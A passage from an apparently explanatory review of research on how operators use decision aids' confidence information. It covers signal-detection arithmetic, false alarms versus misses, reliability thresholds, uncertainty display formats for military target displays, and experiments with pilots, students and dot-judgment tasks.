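Independent errors matter more. If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 2, their ideal team d′ is 2.83. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, as might happen when both are looking at the same foggy image, it falls to 2.31. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* accordingly recommends teaming people with aids only when their abilities complement each other. An air-defence operator who sees only the aid's symbol may have a d′ close to zero, and the formula then gives a team d′ about equal to the aid's, however well the display presents the aid's confidence.

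### One hundred recommendations

The formula assumes that the operator examines every case. In practice, the main use of confidence is probably to decide which cases to examine. Numbers from an experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) can illustrate this. Students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, and an aid recommended one of them. In each block of 100 missions, the aid labelled 50 recommendations "highly confident", of which 45 were right, and the other 50 "somewhat confident", of which 30 were right. The students knew that the labels meant 90% and 60% correct.

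In unaided practice the two groups of students averaged 84% and 82% correct, at about 14 seconds per mission. Suppose that a check means working out the answer unaided, with 84% accuracy. The possible policies then give these averages:

| Policy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct out of 100 | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 75 | None |
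| Reject all low-confidence advice | 60% | 80% | 65 | None |
| Check 50 missions at random | 92% | 42% | 79.5 | 12 minutes |
| Accept high, check low | 94% | 67% | 87 | 12 minutes |
| Check everything | 84% | 84% | 84 | 23 minutes |

Rejecting low-confidence advice does so badly because there is only one alternative. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than its opposite, and outright rejection pays only when confidence falls below 50%. (An operator who can hold fire or ask for another look has a different choice, and its value depends on the costs of delay.)

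Checking only the low-confidence advice gives 87 correct decisions, compared with 79.5 for the same number of random checks. Each low-confidence check adds 0.24 correct decisions on average, because the student is right in 84% of those cases and the aid in 60%. A random check adds 0.09. Checking high-confidence advice slightly reduces the number of correct decisions, because the student is less accurate than the aid in those cases.

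This last result depends on the checker ignoring the aid's advice. If errors are independent, an ideal operator who combined both judgements in all 100 cases would get about 89 right. This is only two more than with selective checking, and it would take twice as long.

The benefit also depends on how accurate the checks are. If time pressure reduced the accuracy of a check from 84% to 70%, selective checking would give 80 correct decisions. At 60% it would give 75, the same as accepting everything. An operator who cannot check should accept both kinds of advice in this task, so the confidence label cannot improve the decision. The label helps only if the operator has both the means and the time to check. A Patriot operator's 15-second veto window would barely allow one check of the kind these students made, even with a good independent view of the object.

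### Why false alarms and misses do different damage

So far we have treated all of the aid's errors alike, but for a system that raises alerts, the type of error matters. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is getting on with other work while the system is silent. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested that these might be two separate dimensions of trust.

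If operators' responses to an aid's alerts and to its silence are separate, false alarms should make operators slower to act on alerts (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses should make them keep checking the raw data when the aid is silent, which takes attention from other tasks. An ideal operator would keep the two responses separate, because the silence of an aid that never misses anything is trustworthy however many false alarms it gives.

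Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students and analysed data from 31. The students used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching for failures on a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. Two more groups each had an aid that was right in 60% of 80 trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

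As predicted, the misses did not reduce compliance. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's alerts in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as to the perfect aid's (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they looked at the gauge first. Even so, they agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no aid (d′ of 2.04 versus 3.03).

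But the false alarms reduced reliance as well. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid even while the alarm was silent, although they could always trust its silence. One explanation is that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole system. Another is that students checked the gauge to prepare for the next alert, which would have been sensible because alerts came in 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues doubt that this preparation helped much, because the students responded so slowly.

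The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of error is therefore stronger than the evidence for two separate kinds of trust. Dixon and colleagues say their data cannot rule out a single underlying process. Research on driver warnings is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance hardly changed.

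An overall reliability of "60%" would be accurate for both imperfect aids but wouldn't tell the operator how to respond to each. The operator should act at once on any alert from the miss-prone aid, and ignore the gauge while the false-alarm-prone aid is silent. Separate figures for how often alerts are right and how often silence is right would support both decisions. Likelihood alarms, which have several levels, don't help with misses but should also protect compliance, because a false alarm labelled "possible" does less to discredit an alarm labelled "almost certain".

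### Is there a minimum reliability?

Designers often cite a threshold of about 70% reliability, below which an aid is said to be worse than no aid. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which covered 35 comparisons from 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

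A later re-analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration suggested that the threshold was much less certain. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analysed the size of each effect, rather than its statistical significance, in 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much an aid helped. One visual-search aid that was 67% reliable produced very large benefits, while an 80% reliable aid for drone operators produced none.

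Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without them there would be no threshold to estimate. In both, the harm was to tasks other than the operator's main one, which suggests that a poor aid is most damaging when it competes with other work for attention. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still gives the threshold as 70–75%.

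The combination formula does not produce a threshold either. If the two kinds of object are equally common, an unbiased aid that is 70% reliable has a d′ of about 1.05. Combining it ideally with a person whose d′ is 1.5 would raise accuracy from 77% to 82%. If such an aid does harm, the cause must be how people use it or the time and attention they spend on it.

Overall reliability is a poor basis for a threshold because it depends on how many easy negatives the tester counts. Rein and colleagues found that software for predicting conflicts between aircraft exceeded the 65% estimate when they counted all the harmless pairs it had correctly ignored, but fell short when they counted none. Another aid they analyzed was 95% reliable overall but caught only 40% of the signals.

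A 70% rule would also mislead if applied to individual recommendations. In the 100-mission example, the "somewhat confident" advice was only 60% reliable, but it contributed to the best result because its label showed the operator where to check.

### Attention and its limits

Unlike the ideal operator, who reads every cue without time or effort, real operators have to choose what to look at. According to theories of supervisory monitoring, they look where they expect to find the most valuable information for the task. Tatasciore and colleagues apply this to confidence ratings, reasoning that a low rating should increase the expected value of checking and a high rating should reduce it. The "accept high, check low" policy requires this same pattern of checking.

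The same mechanism explains how showing confidence could backfire. Under that policy, the operator misses all five wrong recommendations with high confidence. If a change in conditions made the aid overconfident, as cloud did to the classifiers that Lehmann and colleagues tested, the operator would miss many more, because the display would direct attention away from them. A steady series of high ratings could also encourage complacency, or insufficient monitoring, by making the system look highly reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems.

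Expected value also applies to reading the display. If almost every recommendation is labelled "high", reading the label rarely changes what the operator does, so the operator may stop looking. A check also has to be worth more than anything else the operator could do in that time. In the 100-mission example, a 14-second check of a low-confidence recommendation gains an average of 0.24 correct decisions. If spending that time on another task would gain more, even an ideal operator should skip the check.

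Multiple-resource theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, holds that people have partly separate mental resources for seeing and hearing, for spatial and verbal information, and for perceiving and responding. Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same resources. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, steering and reading the gauge both required vision, so students had to look away from the target to check the gauge. A percentage beside a symbol would compete in the same way with searching a video feed. A spoken warning should interfere less with the search but more with radio traffic. Even with separate resources, interpreting either message and deciding what to do still takes effort.

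People often turn to heuristics, or mental shortcuts, when they are short of time or have too much information (Parakh and Feigh, 2026, *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*). Operators under time pressure may therefore ignore some of the cues in front of them, and the effect depends on which ones. Those who ignore the confidence rating get no benefit from it and lose any time they spent on it. Those who use only the rating may adopt a simple rule such as "accept high, reject low", which in the 100-mission example gives 65 correct decisions, ten fewer than accepting everything.

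### Rival predictions

Under these theories, an uncertainty display might guide operators' checking, replace it, or only add to their work. Each outcome would produce a different pattern of results when compared with the same aid without the display.

| Measure | Display guides checking | Display replaces checking | Display adds to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | About the same | Falls sharply for low-confidence advice | The same or lower |
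| Wrong advice rejected | Rises overall | Rises for low confidence, falls for high | The same or lower |
| Sensitivity to whether advice is right | Rises | No better than the confidence ratings alone allow | The same or lower |
| Decision time | Longer for low confidence, shorter for high | Short for both | Longer for both |
| Performance on a second task | The same or better | The same or better | Worse |

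In the 100-mission example, checking 50 low-confidence cases instead of 50 random ones raises the operator's sensitivity to whether advice is right from a d′ of 1.2 to 2.0. An operator who accepts all high-confidence advice and rejects all low-confidence advice has a d′ of 1.1, all of which comes from the aid's ratings. A study that reported only how often people rejected wrong advice would rank this operator above the one who checks the low-confidence cases, at 80% against 67%, even though the operator who checks makes 22 more correct decisions.

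The theories' predictions differ most for busy operators. If operators use the displayed confidence to decide what to check, it should become more useful as they have time for fewer checks, until they have time for none. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with a second task may depend more on confidence ratings. If the display mainly adds to the workload, it should harm busy operators most. An experiment can separate these predictions by varying the second task and the time limit while keeping the aid and its errors the same.

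## Experiments on how to draw uncertainty

An aid that estimates a 70% chance that an object is hostile can display "70%", fade the object's symbol or fill seven dots out of ten. These formats convey the same information, but they differ in how long operators take to read them, how easy they are to misread and how much of the scene they cover.

### The formats and what they cost

Few experiments have timed these formats against one another, so the costs below are estimates based on what the reader has to do.

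| Format | What the operator sees | Space | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "70%" beside the label | Three or four characters | A direct look at each object |
| Word | "Probable" | About ten characters | A direct look, plus knowledge of the scale |
| Bar | A strip, 70% filled | A strip beside the box | Quick for a rough value |
| Row of dots | Seven of ten dots filled | Much the same as a bar | Quick to estimate, slower to count |
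| Colour or blur | A lighter or fuzzier mark | None | A glance, but no exact value |
| Degraded icon | A broken-up symbol, or a blend of hostile and friendly | None | A glance, after some practice |
| Ring or ellipse | The area where the object probably is | Grows with the uncertainty | Quick, if the operator knows what share of cases it covers |
| Animated samples | A mark that keeps changing between possible values | None, or that of a bar | Several seconds of watching |
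| Multi-level alarm | One of several lights or tones | Very little | Very short |
| Identity symbol | A special outline for "suspect" or "unknown" | None | Very short for trained staff |

A number shows uncertainty most exactly, but the operator has to look directly at it to read it. If each look takes at least a quarter of a second, reading 20 labels takes at least five seconds, a third of a Patriot operator's veto window. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes mixed results for percentages and attributes some of the difficulty to people's trouble interpreting probabilities.

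People give too little weight to changes in percentages near 100%, according to *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report. A rise from 95% to 99% cuts errors from one in 20 to one in 100, but moves the end of a 50-pixel bar by only two pixels. A row of ten dots can be worse. If the software rounds to the nearest 10%, 96% confidence fills all ten dots, so an aid that errs once in 25 cases looks infallible.

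Phrases such as "somewhat likely" avoid the false precision of numbers. Cha and colleagues cite several experiments in which people given such phrases made decisions as well as, and sometimes better than, people given numbers. The designer and the operator still have to agree on what "likely" means.

Frequencies, such as "7 out of 10", are a compromise between words and percentages. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which frequencies conveyed uncertainty better than percentages did, especially to people less comfortable with numbers. If a frequency is drawn as a set of icons, the filled ones should probably be kept together, because *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk* cites evidence that people find scattered icons harder to understand than grouped ones.

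### Which features people read as doubt

Colour, blur and similar features take no extra space, but only some of them suggest uncertainty to someone who hasn't been taught what they mean. In *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012) asked 72 students and professionals with mapping experience to rate sets of three symbols that ran from certain to uncertain, on a scale from 1 (illogical) to 7 (logical). In the basic sets, the symbols differed in only one visual feature.

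Fuzziness, lightness and the distance of a mark from the centre of the symbol received average ratings above 5. Arrangement, size and transparency averaged between 4 and 5. Colour saturation, hue, orientation and shape all averaged below 4, although designers had often recommended saturation. People expected fuzzier, lighter or smaller symbols to be less certain. The low rating for hue is a reason not to use green, amber and red as a confidence scale, particularly because red usually means "hostile" on military displays.

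A second experiment tested whether people could use the symbols. Thirty people compared two map regions, each with nine symbols, and chose the less certain region. They did this 240 times. They took 3.1 seconds on average with simple geometric symbols and 3.8 with pictorial ones, such as a smiley face, with no overall difference in accuracy. Speed and accuracy did not differ significantly between fuzzy and light symbols.

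These symbols showed only uncertainty. MacEachren and colleagues leave open whether one symbol can show both a fact and the uncertainty about it, whether the symbols would work at a small size, and how much the background matters. A symbol on a target display has to show both an identity and the uncertainty about it, be small, and remain readable over a cluttered scene.

The closest evidence on outlines comes from *Evaluating Sketchiness as a Visual Variable for the Depiction of Qualitative Uncertainty* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2012). The study found that sketchy lines, which look hand-drawn, were as intuitive as blurred ones for showing uncertainty, but people preferred dashed lines to sketchy, blurred or grey ones.

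*Where Are You?*, a study of how people judge their location from GPS-like displays, points out that researchers who use such ratings to measure intuitiveness assume that a symbol which feels uncertain also helps people reason about uncertainty. Even someone who reads a display perfectly may decide badly. In the 100-mission example, an operator who read every label correctly but rejected all low-confidence advice did worse than one who ignored the labels.

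### Degraded icons, and how many steps to show

In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz tested a task closer to a military decision. They first confirmed that people could sort and rank degraded or blended icons by uncertainty. People then watched a simulated radar screen and decided whether each contact was hostile (a skull and crossbones icon) or friendly (a dove). One display showed degraded icons with probabilities, another showed clear icons with probabilities, and a third showed degraded icons alone.

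People who had only degraded icons did better on some measures than people who had the other two displays, and equally well on the rest. Adding a number to a degraded icon therefore did not measurably help, perhaps because the number took time to read and repeated what the icon already showed. But all three displays showed uncertainty, so the comparison does not show whether any of them was better than a plain icon.

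In *Displaying uncertainty* (2005), Bisantz and colleagues went on to vary both the format and the number of steps into which the display divided the uncertainty. In a simulated stock-buying task, the format made little difference, but people did better with finer steps. In a further experiment, people described what range of probabilities each symbol could represent, and their answers were very similar across people and formats. Bartlett and McCarley later found no effect of format on aided decisions. If a format is legible and people understand it, its exact appearance may matter less than how much information it conveys.

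In theory, showing confidence in finer steps has diminishing returns. The earlier example paired a person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0. When half the objects are hostile, the ideal team is right in 87.2% of cases if the aid gives only "hostile" or "friendly", and in 89.4% if it gives fully graded evidence. If the aid instead adds "probably" to every answer in which it is less than 88% confident, the team is right in 88.8% of cases, which achieves about 70% of the gain from fully graded evidence.

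Operators can learn the levels of a multi-level alarm and recognise them without reading a scale, which is a good argument for using such alarms. However, small changes in confidence near the boundary between two levels can make the alarm switch back and forth. Designers can reduce the switching by requiring confidence to pass the boundary by some margin before the level changes, though this makes the display slightly out of date.

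### Symbols for partly known objects

Military symbol standards already divide identity into steps. The US standard, MIL-STD-2525, includes friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. It also separates "pending", for an object not yet evaluated, from "unknown", for one evaluated but not identified. Recent versions give assumed friends, suspects and pending objects a dashed outline.

These symbols take no extra space, and trained operators already know them. Dashes also match the preference that Boukhelifa and colleagues found. However, the standard also uses a dashed outline for planned or expected units, which could confuse operators.

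The categories are a poor substitute for a probability. "Suspect" could cover one track that is 55% likely to be hostile and another that is 90% likely. If software assigns the category, the operator also needs to know that no person has confirmed it. Anyone who moves between systems could also misread "unknown". On the rifle interrogator it means only that no friendly transponder replied, but on a standard display it means that somebody tried to identify the object and failed.

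### Rings and moving samples

A ring works for uncertainty about position because it marks the area in which the object might be. If the position error has a standard deviation of σ in every direction and follows a normal distribution, the chance that a ring of radius r contains the object is:

P = 1 − e^(−r² / 2σ²)

A ring with a radius of one standard deviation contains the object only 39% of the time. To reach 95%, the radius has to be 2.45 times as large. The earlier track had a standard deviation of 206 metres after 20 seconds without a measurement, so its 95% ring would have a radius of about 505 metres and would also include the other aircraft 300 metres away. An operator who doesn't know which kind of ring is on the screen may search far too small an area.

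Larkin and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory describe another misreading in the journal of DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre (2020). Hurricane forecasts often show a cone that widens as the storm's future path becomes less certain, and many people think this means the storm itself will grow. An operator might similarly mistake a large ring for a large formation.

Rings can still help. Cha and colleagues describe a prototype for identifying air threats, built by Riveiro and colleagues, that drew circles for uncertain positions and varied the thickness of a line for uncertain sensor values. People using this display needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification than people without it. Less hesitation is an improvement only if the identifications are at least as accurate.

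Animated samples, or hypothetical outcome plots, show uncertainty as a series of possible outcomes drawn at random from the aid's estimate. An object that is 70% likely to be hostile would appear hostile in about seven frames out of ten. The viewer needs no statistical training because likelier outcomes appear more often. Gardony and colleagues, summarising work by Hullman and colleagues (2015) and Kale and colleagues (2019), report that people judge distributions better from such animations than from error bars or violin plots (shapes whose width shows how likely each value is).

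People often misread those statistical charts, so animation's advantage over them does not show that it would work better than a plain bar or a number on a target display. *Visual Analytics and Uncertainty* (MacEachren, 2015) found little evidence at the time that animated displays of uncertainty had any advantage over static ones.

Animation also costs time, because the viewer is in effect taking a poll. After n independent frames, the margin of error on a proportion p, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

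margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

To estimate a true probability of 80% to within ten percentage points, a viewer has to watch about 61 frames, which takes 15 seconds at four frames a second. The soldiers whom Gardony and colleagues tested in virtual reality took 3.3 seconds on average to decide. In that time a viewer could see about 13 frames, which gives a margin of error of 22 percentage points. Showing the frames faster would help only if the viewer could still tell them apart.

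The researchers' own hybrid display showed the estimated threat as a bar or a row of ten dots above the target box. The estimate changed ten times a second, by smaller amounts as the target approached. Viewers could read the current estimate at once and judge its uncertainty from how much it jumped. The display had little effect on the soldiers' errors.

### Why target boxes are a special problem

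The visual features that best suggest doubt, such as blur and transparency, also make things hard to see. This does little harm on a map, where the symbol stands for an object the reader could not see anyway. But a target box or highlight lies over a live view of the object, and the operator needs that view to check the label. Blur can obscure a person's hands or uniform. Transparency leaves the object visible but makes the mark draw less attention to it.

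Fainter marks are especially hard to see in sunlight on see-through headsets, which add light to the scene but cannot easily darken it. If a full-strength box is 10% brighter than a sunlit wall, a box at 30% strength is only 3% brighter and may disappear. The U.S. Army's *Researchers help Soldiers find targets with augmented reality* describes low-contrast dimming highlights meant to overcome bright daylight, but using a fainter mark for doubtful objects would need a separate test.

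Fading doubtful labels may also draw attention to the wrong objects. The theory of selective checking implies that operators should look hardest at these labels, but fading makes them the easiest to overlook. DSIAC also notes that a person the aid labels harmless with high confidence may stand out more than a person it labels a threat with low confidence.

A separate gauge doesn't hide anything, but it adds clutter. With six boxes in view, six gauges draw attention away from the scene, and the operator has to look at each one and match it to its box. Larkin and colleagues argue that a percentage beside a box uses up visual working memory, because the viewer has to keep the object, its box and the percentage in mind together. They also note that crowded items are harder to tell apart, especially away from the centre of gaze.

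One compromise is to keep every box at full brightness and use a dashed outline for low confidence. This would keep the object clear and make low-confidence boxes easy to find, although the line studies did not test dashed outlines on target boxes. Another is to show the gauge only for the object the operator has selected, which reduces clutter but doesn't help the operator choose what to select.

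Cha and colleagues describe two experiments on choosing plans for unmanned vehicles, which also suggest caution about transparency. In the first, adding projected outcomes and translucent uncertainty marks to an explanation of the aid's reasoning did not further improve performance. In the second, uncertainty information did improve performance when hollow circles marked uncertain outcomes and yellow text at the same height gave the reason. The designers had also changed several other things, so the gain may owe more to the stated reason than to the hollow circles.

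### Showing which sensors disagree

All the formats so far show a single overall level of doubt. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose a cockpit display that would also show where the doubt comes from, by showing how far the evidence from each sensor supports identifying an object as friendly, neutral or enemy. They present the design, which comes from the Air Force Institute of Technology, without any test on pilots.

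It relies on subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and ignorance that add up to 100%. Ignorance is the share that the evidence doesn't settle either way. In the standard version, an overall probability combines these with the base rate:

probability = belief + base rate × ignorance

Suppose 10% of objects are enemies. A sensor with 50% belief in "enemy", 10% disbelief and 40% ignorance gives a probability of 54%. So does a sensor with 54% belief, 46% disbelief and no ignorance. An operator who saw only "54%" could not tell that the first sensor needs a better look at the object, while the second has plenty of conflicting evidence.

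Combining the sensors' opinions can hide a conflict between them. For example, one sensor might report 80% belief in "enemy", no disbelief and 20% ignorance, while another reports 10% belief, 70% disbelief and 20% ignorance. A common rule for merging such opinions, from a paper that Couch and Miller cite, gives 50% belief, 39% disbelief and 11% ignorance. The merged opinion contains less ignorance than either sensor reported, even though the sensors disagree. Showing the two opinions separately would expose the disagreement.

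In Couch and Miller's example of a conflict, the overall result is "enemy" although one sensor also supports "neutral". The pilot could decide which sensors to rely on or seek more information, but that takes time and knowledge of how each sensor fails. Three sensors and three possible identities already give nine values for one aircraft, so the format seems better suited to a single selected object than to every object on the screen.

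### How the Army's recommendations hold up

Larkin and colleagues, writing in DSIAC, made seven recommendations for target-recognition displays, five on appearance and two on testing. They described the recommendations as initial and based them mainly on general research into vision and attention.

| Recommendation | In its favour | Against it, or still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grade threat information continuously | Finer steps improved decisions in *Displaying uncertainty* | In theory, four levels give most of the benefit |
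| Highlight the object itself, without a separate box | Soft highlights did less harm to the detection of unmarked targets in work by Kneusel and Mozer | A soft glow brought soldiers little benefit and more frustration in the 2022 checkpoint simulation |
| Build confidence into the highlight | Degraded icons did at least as well without numbers as with them | A faint highlight may hide the doubtful cases |
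| Use yellow | Two simulator experiments used it successfully | Both were indoors, and yellow means "unknown" in military symbols |
| Change the highlight gradually | Sudden changes distract people from their main task | A gradual change may go unnoticed when it matters |
| Test with threats that change | People conceal and draw weapons | Most format studies used unchanging cases |
| Test with missed and falsely marked targets | Real aids make both errors | Symbol-rating studies include neither |

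The first recommendation conflicts with a principle in the Army laboratory's own 2019 report, where Cha and colleagues reproduce a standard list of 13 display principles. One of these advises discrete colour changes over gradual ones because people are bad at judging a shade in isolation. A design can follow both if the software calculates confidence on a continuous scale but the display shows it in a few clearly different levels.

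Larkin and colleagues propose making the highlight brighter as the probability of a threat rises. This keeps known friends from standing out, which solves one of the problems they identified. But a single brightness scale cannot show whether doubt comes from a poor image or an unfamiliar object.

Gradual change seems the most debatable of the five recommendations on appearance. It makes sense when the aid's confidence is merely fluctuating, since a flickering highlight would distract the operator, but much less when somebody draws a weapon. Larkin and colleagues themselves warn that people learn to ignore a place where the display has shown a non-threat and may then miss a change there. A better rule might be to smooth small fluctuations and show large, sustained changes abruptly.

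The two recommendations on testing are the best supported, because the usual studies of display formats leave out the operator's most important task, which is finding targets, including those the system has not marked. Participants either rate symbols, which involves no searching, or classify marked contacts, which does not show whether they would find unmarked ones. Studies of computer aids that drew conventional outlines around possible tumours on medical scans found very little net gain in detection. Larkin and colleagues expect a trade-off between responding quickly to marked targets and finding unmarked ones, and a test that includes only marked targets would favour whichever highlight attracts the most attention.

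## Experiments on showing confidence case by case

Most of the format studies gave every participant some kind of uncertainty display, so they cannot show whether people decide better with one than without. Other experiments compare people who see an aid's confidence in each case with people who don't. Some found a clear benefit and others found none, largely because the confidence levels they used differed in what action they indicated.

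### Pilots in simulated icing

The best-known success comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots used a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

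The pilots who saw the aid's confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This suggests that the display helped pilots avoid mistakes and also recover from them, because a pilot who knows the advice was doubtful has a reason to abandon it early.

A graph showed the aid's confidence as high, variable or low. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots commonly reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was correct. This is disuse, but it was sensible for a pilot with only two possible responses and no other evidence, because the advice was wrong more often than right.

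The experiment was small, with two groups of 15 people, although it included 840 approaches in total. But the participants were experienced professionals doing a realistic version of their own job, which is rare in this literature.

### Two hundred missions with a vehicle-selection aid

The largest of the controlled tests, by Tatasciore and colleagues, found no overall benefit. The 100-mission example used earlier comes from this study. It tested 131 undergraduates, 67 with confidence labels and 64 without. Each student completed 200 missions, choosing one of two uninhabited vehicles for each, and could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

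A student compared the two vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them to find the better one. The importance of each criterion changed from mission to mission. Four symbols on a map showed environmental factors such as rain, but only those on a vehicle's path mattered. The student had 25 seconds to accept the aid's choice or take the other vehicle, and learned after each mission whether the aid and the decision had been right.

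The aid was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had missed a relevant factor, miscalculated the effect of one, or both. The researchers also put these errors into 10% of the correct recommendations without changing the answer, so finding an error did not prove that the recommendation was wrong. Students in the labelled group learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%.

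| Measure | No confidence labels | Confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 89% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 72% |
| Sensitivity to whether advice was right (d′) | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 11.1 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.44 | 4.32 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.44 | 2.57 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The students had not ignored the labels, though, as a comparison within the labelled group shows:

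| Measure | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c; negative means leaning towards accepting) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.47 | 4.18 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in sensitivity. The labels changed how willing students were to accept advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

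Students without labels rejected 73% of wrong advice, almost the same as the 74% for advice marked "somewhat confident". So the low-confidence label did not noticeably help students catch errors, and the high-confidence label led them to catch fewer. This did little harm here because only five in every 100 recommendations were both wrong and marked "highly confident". It would matter more with an aid that marked wrong advice "highly confident" more often. If students kept the same habits, they would accept 36% of that advice, compared with 27% of wrong advice without labels.

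Judging by their averages, the students rejected about 37% of the low-confidence advice, close to the 40% that was wrong, whereas the pilots tended to reject all of it. The students made much less use of the high-confidence label. Given their own d′, the formula for the ideal cutoff gives a c of about −0.22 for advice that is right 60% of the time, and the students matched that almost exactly. For advice that is right 90% of the time, the ideal c is about −1.2, and they went less than halfway there.

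The students also kept checking the recommendations. A student who accepted every "highly confident" recommendation without looking at the data would have been right on 45 missions out of 50. The students actually spent about ten seconds on each and were right on about 44. Skipping those checks would therefore have saved them a lot of time, but the experiment gave them no other task to spend it on.

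The labels also could not have improved accuracy much. A student with a d′ of 1.99 who checked every mission and gave the advice exactly the right weight would get about 87 missions in 100 right without labels and a little under 89 with them. An experiment with about 65 people in each group would probably miss a difference of one or two percentage points, even if every student used the labels perfectly. The result is good evidence against a large benefit in this task, but weaker evidence against one from labels that carry more information.

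The labels may have helped more in this experiment than they would in practice. The researchers assigned them to missions at random, within the fixed numbers of right and wrong recommendations, so low confidence did not mean that the mission was harder. A real aid is likely to be least confident about blurred or ambiguous objects, which the operator will often find hard too. Operators would then check low-confidence cases less accurately than the students did.

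### The same students with the aid's reasoning on display

Every student did half of the missions with a more transparent display. It showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion, how the aid had calculated the scores and which environmental factors it had included. If the aid had missed a factor, that factor's symbol did not appear on the graph.

Unlike the confidence labels, this display improved almost everything that Tatasciore and colleagues measured. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.81 to 2.15, correct decisions took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and average workload fell from 4.52 to 4.24. Trust and usability ratings also rose. But students still rejected wrong advice 72–73% of the time, even though the display showed the aid's slips. They improved by accepting correct advice more often. Students without confidence labels accepted it 91% of the time instead of 85%, and those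 with labels accepted it 91% of the time instead of 87%.

The researchers had hoped the two kinds of information would work together, with a low-confidence label prompting students to study the aid's reasoning. They had some reason to expect this, because Gegoff and colleagues had found that transparency changed how people responded to an aid's stated overall reliability. But the confidence labels did not make the transparent display more useful, and students still accepted more wrong advice when confidence was high, even with the transparent display.

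### Coloured dots and an aid that is right 93% of the time

The labels in the 200-mission experiment offered little useful information, but people can also fail to use confidence information that would have helped them. Bartlett and McCarley showed people images made of blue and orange dots and asked which colour dominated. Each dot had a 52% chance of being one colour and a 48% chance of being the other. Before each image appeared, an aid that was right 93% of the time displayed its answer for one second.

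The researchers ran three experiments with different people and analysed data from 36 participants in each. In the first and third, the aid gave its verdict with a strength rating, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants learned that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second, the aid gave only its verdict. In the third, participants also gained or lost five points for each answer, to encourage them to use the aid well.

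The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without, so the ratings made no measurable difference. In all three experiments, participants improved from about 84% correct to about 90%. The aid was more accurate than that, so they would have done better by repeating its answers.

The ratings would have been hard to interpret. From the way the researchers generated them, it follows that:

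odds that the aid is right = e^(3 × rating)

A rating of 2.14 therefore meant odds of about 600 to 1, while a rating of 0.2 meant less than 2 to 1, but the participants did not know this. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, used the same kind of task to test whether a percentage would help. They compared raw ratings, likelihood ratios and confidence ratings in two experiments, then tried words, with and without a spatial display, in a third. Performance was similar in every format and remained far below the ideal.

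Participants could have benefited from the ratings by following a simple rule, which was to trust the aid when it was at least 80% confident and rely on their own eyes otherwise. The aid was less than 80% confident on about 12% of images, and those images contained nearly two-thirds of its errors. If participants' errors were independent of the aid's, this rule would have made them right about 95% of the time, compared with the 90% they achieved and the 93% the aid achieved alone. Bartlett and McCarley suggest a rule of this kind and are unsure why nobody seems to have found it. They suggest that participants may have been saving effort, because they had to read the rating and then remember it while they looked at the image.

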